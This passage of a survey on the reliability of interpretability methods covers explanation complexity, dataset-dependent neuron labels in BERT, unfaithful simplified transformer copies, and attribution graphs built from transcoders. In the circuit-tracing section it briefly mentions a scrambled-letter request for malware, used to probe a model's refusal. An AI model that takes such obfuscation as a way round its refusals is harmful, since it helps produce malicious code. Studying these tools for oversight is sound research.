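Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" inside the unit circle and "no" outside it. If a decision tree's tests can only compare a point's height with a number, there are data distributions on which no tree is accurate. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can reach any accuracy on any distribution. But no fixed depth is enough for every distribution, because the tree needs more lines as the data get closer to the circle. If no data lie between a radius of 1 and 1.01, a polygon with 23 sides fits into this gap, so 23 tests are enough to classify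 every data point correctly. If the gap ends at 1.0001, the polygon needs 223 sides.

Bressan and colleagues prove that, for simple families of tests and any classifier, either trees can't always approximate the classifier, or they can but with no general limit on depth, or a single depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy. A tree of that depth may still be far too large for a person to read, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

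### When the global question is easier

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare the difficulty of local and global explanation for models with binary features and outputs. A sufficient reason for one input is a set of features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason is a single set of features that does this for every input.

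They cover three types of model: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; neural networks with ReLUs; and perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Problems marked NP or coNP have no known fast algorithm. Those marked Σ₂ or Π₂ are probably harder still, since they are thought to stay hard even with a method that solves NP problems instantly.

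| Task | Decision diagram (local / global) | Neural network (local / global) | Perceptron (local / global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | fast / fast | coNP / coNP | fast / coNP |
| Find the smallest one | NP / fast | Σ₂ / coNP | fast / coNP |
| Check that a feature is redundant | coNP / fast | Π₂ / coNP | coNP / coNP |
| Check that a feature is necessary | fast / fast | fast / coNP | fast / fast |

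For a perceptron, the smallest local reason is easy to find because each feature's contribution is its weight times its value. The reason consists of the features with the largest contributions, added in order until the rest can no longer change the outcome. Finding the smallest global reason requires checking every combination of values, to see whether any brings the total so close to the threshold that a small weight decides the result.

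For decision diagrams and neural networks, the smallest global reason is easier to find than the smallest local one. One input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a model has only one minimal global reason. It consists of every feature that, changed on its own, can flip the output for at least one input. Changing any other feature on its own never affects the output, so changing all the others one after another doesn't either.

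The global reason may be easier to find, but it can be much longer. Suppose ten features select one of 1,024 other features, and the output is the selected feature's value. Eleven features are enough to explain any one prediction, but the global reason contains all 1,034. It also doesn't describe how those features determine the output, so it explains much less than a surrogate does.

The proof that a model has only one minimal global reason works by changing features one at a time, which may produce inputs that never occur. For example, if x₁ = x₂ in all real data, either feature alone is a sufficient reason for the model f = x₁ on those data, so the model has two minimal reasons. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show more generally in *Hard to Explain* that the input distribution can strongly affect how hard a model is to explain.

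*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the definition so that the chosen features need to preserve the output only with probability δ, averaged over inputs in the global case. Under this definition, there can be exponentially many minimal global reasons, but finding one is fast for any model if the distribution is a fixed dataset. Finding a minimal local reason on such a dataset is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

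The difference arises because knowing another feature never lowers the global average, but it can lower the probability for a single input. Let the output be "yes" if x₁ or x₂ is 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and consider the input (0, 1). With no features known, the probability of "yes" is 0.75. Knowing that x₁ is 0 lowers it to 0.5. Averaged over all inputs, however, knowing x₁ raises the probability of matching the output from 0.625 to 0.75. A search for a global reason can therefore start with all the features and remove them one at a time until any further removal would bring the average below δ. Removing several features at once would then fail too, whereas in a local search it might still work.

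This fast algorithm can give trivial answers on real measurements, for the same reason that conditional SHAP can. If no two patients have the same blood pressure, blood pressure alone counts as a global sufficient reason, even if the model ignores it.

### A global tree that nobody writes out

A global explanation that is too long to read can still keep local explanations consistent. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) derive all their local explanations from one decision tree without building the whole tree. Each explanation is a certificate, a set of features that nearly determines the output. If these features keep the input's values and the rest are drawn at random, the output changes with probability at most ε.

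The algorithm chooses features by noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature has a small chance p of being redrawn at random. It picks the feature whose value, once known, lowers noise sensitivity most on average. It then fixes that feature at the input's value and repeats the search on the remaining features. After a set number of steps, it tests the certificate on random samples and reports failure if the output changes too often.

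Every explanation starts with the same feature. Inputs with the same value for that feature also get the same second feature, and so on, provided the software reuses its estimates. Each explanation is therefore one path through a common tree, and unlike overlapping linear models, two paths can't give conflicting rules for the same input. A tree with 30 levels can have over a billion leaves, but explaining one input takes only 30 steps. One can also write out only the top few levels, or measure how similar two inputs are by how many levels their paths share.

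Noise sensitivity can detect features that matter only in combination. Suppose the output is "yes" if exactly one of two features is 1, and all other features are irrelevant. Knowing any single feature leaves the output at 50–50. Anchors, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues, adds whichever feature makes the output most predictable, so it may select all the irrelevant features. With p = 0.1, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged.

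Blanc and colleagues prove that their method succeeds on all but a share δ of inputs. They also bound the size of the certificates in terms of ε, δ and the average size C of the smallest perfect certificates, regardless of the total number of features. The bound is very loose. One step of the proof limits the depth of a tree to C²/(εδ)⁹, up to a constant factor. For C = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, this expression equals 4 × 10¹⁸.

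Bressan and colleagues object that such certificates don't give a global interpretation, because that would require combining the certificates for every possible input. The proof also requires binary features and inputs drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of them. For black-and-white images, almost all of those combinations look like static, so a certificate could hold on random samples and still fail on real pictures. Blanc and colleagues doubt that these restrictions are necessary, but their method for choosing the tree's features has no guarantee without them.

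## Does an explanation that fits known data predict behaviour on new data?

Even two collections of real inputs can differ so much that an explanation holds on one and fails on the other. Researchers often explain part of a language model by looking at how it responds to the sentences in one dataset, then treat the result as a fact about the model. Such an explanation covers only that dataset, and it must be tested on other text to find out whether it holds more widely.

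### One neuron in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's last layer turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they took the ten sentences with the highest values in that position and looked for something the sentences had in common.

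Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 included several about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences described past events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each list suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings are unrelated.

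To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection, 203,736 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text, and had two annotators look at each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random draw. Some sets came from random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of the 768 numbers.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
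|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the average was 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average probably comes from few neurons. The annotated sets for the four collections contain 5, 8, 6 and 6 neurons, which add up to 25, so the annotators can't have seen all 25 neurons in every collection.

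The result for random directions is more worrying, because a pattern that appears as often in random directions as in neurons is no evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe the same kind of false positive in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They report that feature attribution, causal analysis and several other methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative, and the random directions for BERT are a simple example.

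### Why the patterns changed

Suppose each sentence has two coordinates, and the first is the neuron's activation. In one collection, sentences about songs lie near (3, 5) and sentences about jobs near (1, 4). In another, sentences with dates lie near (3, −5) and sentences about animals near (1, −4). The sentences that activate the neuron most are about songs in the first collection and contain dates in the second, although the activation is about 3 for both. The pattern comes from whichever cluster lies farthest along the neuron's direction.

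BERT's embeddings have both properties that this example requires. The collections occupy different regions, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its embedding. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the farthest sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked the second property by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are low, so closeness may explain only part of the effect.

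A few unusual sentences also came up repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest supplied 48% of all top sentences, though the patterns still changed when the researchers left these questions out. Annotators may have seen some patterns that weren't there, since one person reported about 0.6 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

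Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an embedding can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

They looked for the first two by dividing the sentences of each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counting how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. By chance, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups in 1.7% of cases. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a steady rise in all four collections or a steady fall in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT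 does have some global directions, but most directions that look meaningful in one collection are meaningful only in that collection.

### Single neurons in newer models

Results like these led many researchers to give up on single neurons and turn to tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Work from late 2026 suggests that they were too pessimistic about neurons.

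The neurons in this newer work are units inside a model's feed-forward layers. A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different roles, so Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), counts them separately as half-neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the half-neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main role and about 7% have two related roles. Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

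Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until it turned out that the neuron was detecting that the next word was "boat". The software had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

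A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model by using them to make predictions. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Passages that nearly fit the description would be a stricter test than random text. The descriptions could also be used to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence that a description extends beyond the known data, though only for very strong activations. A small sample can still miss a neuron's rare roles, such as a role involving tornadoes in a neuron for Colorado.

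Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, address the BERT result by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Someone who collected its top sentences from computing forums and from religious texts would find two unrelated patterns, much as with neuron 221, but the neuron adds the same name in both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

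Outputs should be more stable than top sentences because a feed-forward neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the model's running state. New data can change the size and sign of this contribution, but not the list itself. The data can still affect when the neuron fires and what later layers do with its contribution.

None of this shows that the BERT experiment was wrong, because its neurons were a different kind of unit. They were coordinates of a finished sentence embedding, which have no fixed output of this type. The experiment's warning still applies to anyone who interprets a newer neuron only from the sentences that activate it most.

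Clear neurons also don't guarantee short explanations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, keeping just the strongest 7.8% of the neurons studied for each token raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 286,000 neurons is too long to read even if each has a single function. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

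Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the prompts. One original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen, and a description that works on ordinary text may not help there. Evidence from practical use is mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

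### Simplified copies of small transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied explanations that predict a model's outputs, which a neuron label drawn from top sentences doesn't do. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, then simplified one component and ran the simplified copy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The copy is a surrogate, so one can measure its fidelity on each kind of input.

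The first task was to match brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The network had two layers, each with one attention head, a component that lets one position take information from earlier ones. The head computes a query for the current position and a key for each earlier one, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match the query best. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

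Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- SVD (singular value decomposition) finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries. They kept only the first few of these directions.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- One-hot attention takes all the information from the single best-matching position and none from the others.

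They fitted the first two on 1,000 training sequences. The third involves no fitting.

A copy of the network that used SVD to keep only four of the 32 dimensions reproduced nearly 100% of its predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets, even with new bracket types filled in. On arrangements not seen in training, the network was still almost always right, but the copy often gave a different answer. Copies made by clustering had the same problem, so forecasts based on either kind of copy would have included failures that did not happen.

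The errors suggest a reason. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between them, so the keys and queries strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even. The simplified heads kept this distinction but encoded the exact depth less precisely, which was good enough on familiar sequences. When they chose the wrong position, it was typically an even number of places from the right one.

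The copy with one-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful on new arrangements, but on sequences nested more than 10 deep it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% of these right. A user who trusted the copy would therefore have overestimated the network's accuracy on deep sequences. The original often gave the correct bracket the most attention, but also gave some to others. If the correct bracket gets 40% and two brackets of another type get 30% each, the other type has 60% in total and the original may predict it, while one-hot attention uses only the correct bracket.

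Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original when the original predicted the character correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because in real code the surrounding text also indicates which bracket comes next.

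The drop was largest for predictions that depend on one specific piece of earlier text, such as a repeated variable name. One head appeared to copy such names by finding an earlier occurrence and repeating what followed it. When Friedman and colleagues reduced this head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the unseen languages.

These figures are less troubling than the bracket result, where the four-dimensional copy passed the ordinary fidelity test almost perfectly. Here, at 75%, the copy was poor even on familiar data, and the same kind of test would have revealed it. Part of the further drop might come from less confident predictions in the unfamiliar languages, which a small error can change more easily. Counting only cases where the original was right reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

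### Too little data, or features that vary too little?

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The simplification may have been fitted on too narrow a dataset, in which case adding unfamiliar inputs would fix it. Or some features that matter on other inputs may vary so little that the simplification drops them even when the data include them.

A simplified copy of a network can match it on all known data and still fail on new data. Suppose a network's internal state has two parts, a and b, and it answers "yes" if a + b is positive. On known data, a is 1 or −1 and b is 0.1 or −0.1, independently and with equal probability, so the sign of a always decides the answer. A copy simplified by SVD to one dimension keeps only a, which accounts for 99% of the variation, and agrees with the network every time. On new inputs, a is 0 and b varies as before, so b alone decides the network's answer.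 The copy gives every input the same answer and agrees with the network half the time.

Fitting on new inputs alone would fix this, because only *b* varies there. But when old and new data are mixed, *a* still varies more than *b* unless over 99% of the data is new. The data explanation is therefore true in one sense, but collecting a more varied dataset may not help much. The simplification needs to select features by their effect on the output.

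Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, provide evidence for the first explanation in language models. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a layer's output and also appear in replacement models. The dictionary of such a tool reflects the directions in which the model's activity is strongest on the fitting data. On other data, the strongest directions can rotate away from it. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch as

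Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where Π_new projects onto the r strongest directions in the new data and Π_dict onto the r main directions of the dictionary. They prove upper and lower limits on the extra loss from projecting onto the wrong directions, both proportional to Δ².

In two dimensions, suppose the average squared activity is 1 along the strongest direction and 0.1 at right angles to it. A dictionary containing only the strongest direction has a mean squared error of 0.1. If the activity rotates by 10 degrees on new data, the same dictionary's error rises only to 0.13, so small rotations do little harm. At 30 degrees, the error is 0.33.

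Their remedy rotates the dictionary onto the strongest directions in the new data and then refits it by regression. It needs the model's activity on new inputs, but no labels or further training. Across several models and kinds of shift, the adjusted dictionaries were at least as faithful as those from every training-based method, including full retraining on the new data.

Refitting can repair much of the damage, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation. The projection loss weights each direction by the strength of the activity along it, so a weak feature that decides the answer, like b in the example, would barely affect the loss. One-hot attention was never fitted to data and still failed on deep nesting, which counts against the first explanation. Both explanations are probably right in different cases.

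After the repair, the same features fire with the same strength as before, but their directions have changed, and Lim and colleagues note that their meanings may change too. Someone who labelled a feature on the old data would have to check the label again. The method also needs data from the new setting, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do there before such data exist.

### Forecasting a rule from familiar inputs

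Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted such a forecast in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single type of bracket. In the training data, every "yes" string was properly nested and every "no" string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every training answer right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but wrong nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

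All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on the test strings most fell into distinct groups that followed one rule or the other. To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked only at its attention on familiar strings. Some models had an attention head that distinguished positions by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. These models usually followed the nesting rule. A similar pattern predicted the rule in 79 further models that turned English statements into questions.

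The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues disabled them in the bracket models, some types turned out to have been making the models less likely to follow the nesting rule. Disabling a head also had effects on familiar strings that were only weakly related to its effects on the test strings. A causal test on known data can therefore mislead about a component's role elsewhere. A correlation can still predict behaviour well, but this one came from comparing many models trained on the same task, and there is usually no such set of models for a single large language model.

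A third group of models answered "yes" to any test string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would give the wrong answer for half of the "no" strings in the familiar data, so the models were not relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. It appeared only in one-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights. An explanation fitted to the familiar strings could reproduce every output on those strings and still omit the shortcut.

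*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses causal evidence instead. The method identifies the internal features that produce correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on a new input. If it does, the answer is more likely to be correct. The paper tests the method on five tasks. Unlike the forecast for brackets, the check requires running the model on the new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict which kinds of input the model will get wrong.

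### Changing the data on purpose

In *Position*, a paper calling for a more predictive science of AI, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose testing interpretations under controlled distribution shifts. The new inputs should preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could produce the same outputs. The misnested strings with equal counts test the nesting rule in this way, because counting no longer gives the right answer. Collecting text from another source is a weaker test, since the shortcut may still work there.

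The test is harder to build for a large language model, because someone has to think of the competing shortcut before testing for it. Nobody who saw only the familiar strings would have looked for the first-bracket rule. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

Biderman and colleagues also want researchers to repeat their analyses on other versions of a model. They cite work on circuits in which the general mechanism stayed the same during training and across model sizes, while the particular neurons changed considerably. A claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 may hold for one checkpoint but not the next, even on the same data.

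## What does a circuit found on one prompt show?

An attribution graph explains a language model's behaviour on a single prompt, the narrowest dataset an explanation can have. It is a diagram of how the model's internal features influenced one another and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs and tests the method on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph describes a modified copy of the model, so its value depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

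### Building the replacement model

A transformer keeps a running state for each token, a list of numbers that every layer adds to. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, transform each token's state separately, and their many non-linear neurons make them hard to trace. A transcoder is a second network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through the feed-forward layers of small language models.

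Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the state at one layer and can write to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer n is

ŷₙ = Σ W(k→n) aₖ,

where the sum runs over layers k up to n, aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→n) holds what those features write to layer n. Training minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the real outputs, plus a penalty

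λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where wᵢ is everything that feature i writes, to all layers, joined into one long list. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

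The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the feed-forward outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, which leaves out easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the prompts of its own memory tasks. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ.

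One reason for the mismatches is that the transcoder was trained on the original model's states, but in the replacement model it receives states that its earlier errors have distorted. Image models show a similar pattern. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing only the late layers did little harm, but performance fell when transcoders replaced every layer for every part of the image.

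### An exact copy for one prompt

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on it and record what happens inside. They then build a local replacement model with three changes:

- The transcoder takes the place of the feed-forward layers.
- The attention proportions and the numbers that normalisation divides by stay fixed at their recorded values.
- At each layer and token, a constant error term makes up the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction.

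If a feed-forward layer outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8. Adding the error terms makes every internal state and output match the original model exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms make up for whatever it misses. A transcoder with random weights would also match exactly once its error terms were added.

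As in Golden's linear maps, fixing these quantities also makes the connections between features linear. A feature takes a weighted sum of the state and becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold. The state is itself a sum of token embeddings, error terms and whatever earlier features wrote, and attention with fixed proportions only moves and mixes these contributions linearly. The input to feature t before its threshold is therefore

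hₜ = Σ aₛ w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t. Each term is one edge of the graph. Token embeddings and error terms have edges of the same kind, without the activation factor.

For example, after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Suppose a feature for "digital" has an activation of 3, attention carries half of its output to the last token, and a "say D" feature gives that input a weight of 2. The edge between the two features is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. Doubling the first activation doubles the edge to 6. In the original model, the same change could also alter the fraction that attention carries, and then the edge would not double.

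The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and edges, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. In the acronym graph, the three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying their first letters, to "DAG".

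The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. In a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the answer "telephone" came from the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the words. The problem is worst on unusual text. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

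### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it farther away. This comparison slightly overstates how well the replacement model fits. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope at its point, but an error term is a constant, so it corrects only the value. If the transcoder approximates x² near x = 3 as x, an error term of 6 gives the correct value of 9, but the slope is 1 instead of 6.

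The graph therefore explains the substitute directly, and explains the original only if the two work alike, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. Ameisen and colleagues call this likeness mechanistic faithfulness. They measure it by changing something inside the original model and checking whether the effects match what the substitute predicts.

In one test, researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how later features in the original model responded. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. This correlation covers only the size of the effects, not their direction, and the original model's attention stayed fixed during the test.

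Some of the agreement is also built in. If the graph has a direct edge from A to B, removing A's output changes B's input by roughly the size of the edge, because the weights between them are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". A real test requires a longer chain, in which A affects B and B affects C.

Another test applied the same small change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their states shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine of 0.8, no rescaling of the replacement model's shift could bring the error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its shift was about the right size at that layer.

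The errors compounded over further layers. The direction of the shift became gradually less accurate, and its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation is the cause. In the original model, the number that a state is divided by rises as the state grows, which restrains the growth, but in the copy that number is fixed. If each layer exaggerated a shift by 20%, the shift would be about six times too large after ten layers.

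Experiments on individual graphs mostly gave the expected results. For "36+59=", the Haiku graph shows one group of features estimating the size of the sum and another working out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These interventions act on the original model, so a badly wrong graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the interventions are coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, often pushed them to negative values instead of zero, and typically used the layer where the effect was largest.

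### What fixed attention hides

Because the proportions are fixed, the graph can show what an attention head carries over from earlier tokens, but not why the head used those tokens. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because its main role was to direct attention.

Sometimes the graph leaves out the whole explanation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before.

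In another example, Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list. It doesn't explain the important step, how the model selects that position, because the selection is already contained in the fixed proportions. If someone moved 1945 to option A, the old graph would still take its information from B.

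Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled in part of this gap. An attention head's score for an earlier token is the product of the current token's state, a fixed matrix and the earlier token's state. If each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs that contribute most to the score, and they record how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

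For "Aunt Sally", they found heads that marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and other heads at the second "Aunt" that attended to such a name. When they prevented the second set of heads from matching on "name of an aunt or uncle" features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. Moving those features to a different option changed the answer. How Haiku identified 1945 as correct remained partly unexplained, because error nodes kept them from tracing the full path.

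The method also revealed unexpected mechanisms. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they didn't. Haiku did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

To separate the contributions of individual heads, however, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the running state, so the edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt. The pairs also explain a head's scores but not the final proportions of attention, which depend on every token's score. With scores of 3, 1 and 1, the first token gets 79% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 3, the first token's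 share falls to 47% although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can also be unfaithful when its error is close to zero. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that replaces every number in a list by its absolute value:

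yᵢ = relu(xᵢ) + relu(−xᵢ).

Most numbers in the training inputs were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. On these data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the two features per number that the formula contains. Olah then made the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) account for 5% of the data. With this change, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected p and produced the whole output for it, although the layer does not treat p specially.

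The sparsity penalty favours this, since one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. Such a feature could be p · relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which outputs exactly p when the input is p. If x₃ falls to 0.5, the real layer returns (1, 1, 0.5) for the first three numbers, but this feature alone would return (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Because there is no error at p, the user would have no warning that the graph wrongly shows the first output depending on all three inputs. Like the simplified attention heads of Friedman and colleagues, the transcoder matches the original on familiar inputs but not on nearby ones.

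Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the slopes of the transcoder and those of the layer:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²,

where J is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though some of the others were still slightly off. A transcoder can cheat by adding features with steep slopes that are barely active. Matching a real model's slopes perfectly may not be desirable either. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the slopes will include traces of those other things, which a clean explanation should leave out. Olah presents all this as a preliminary note with low confidence.

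Single-layer transcoders have to match the model's output at every layer, which limits how far they can misrepresent its computation. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example of the problem this causes in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over many layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features of the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction.

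*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training actively favours such shortcuts. Its example is a hand-built network with two layers that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

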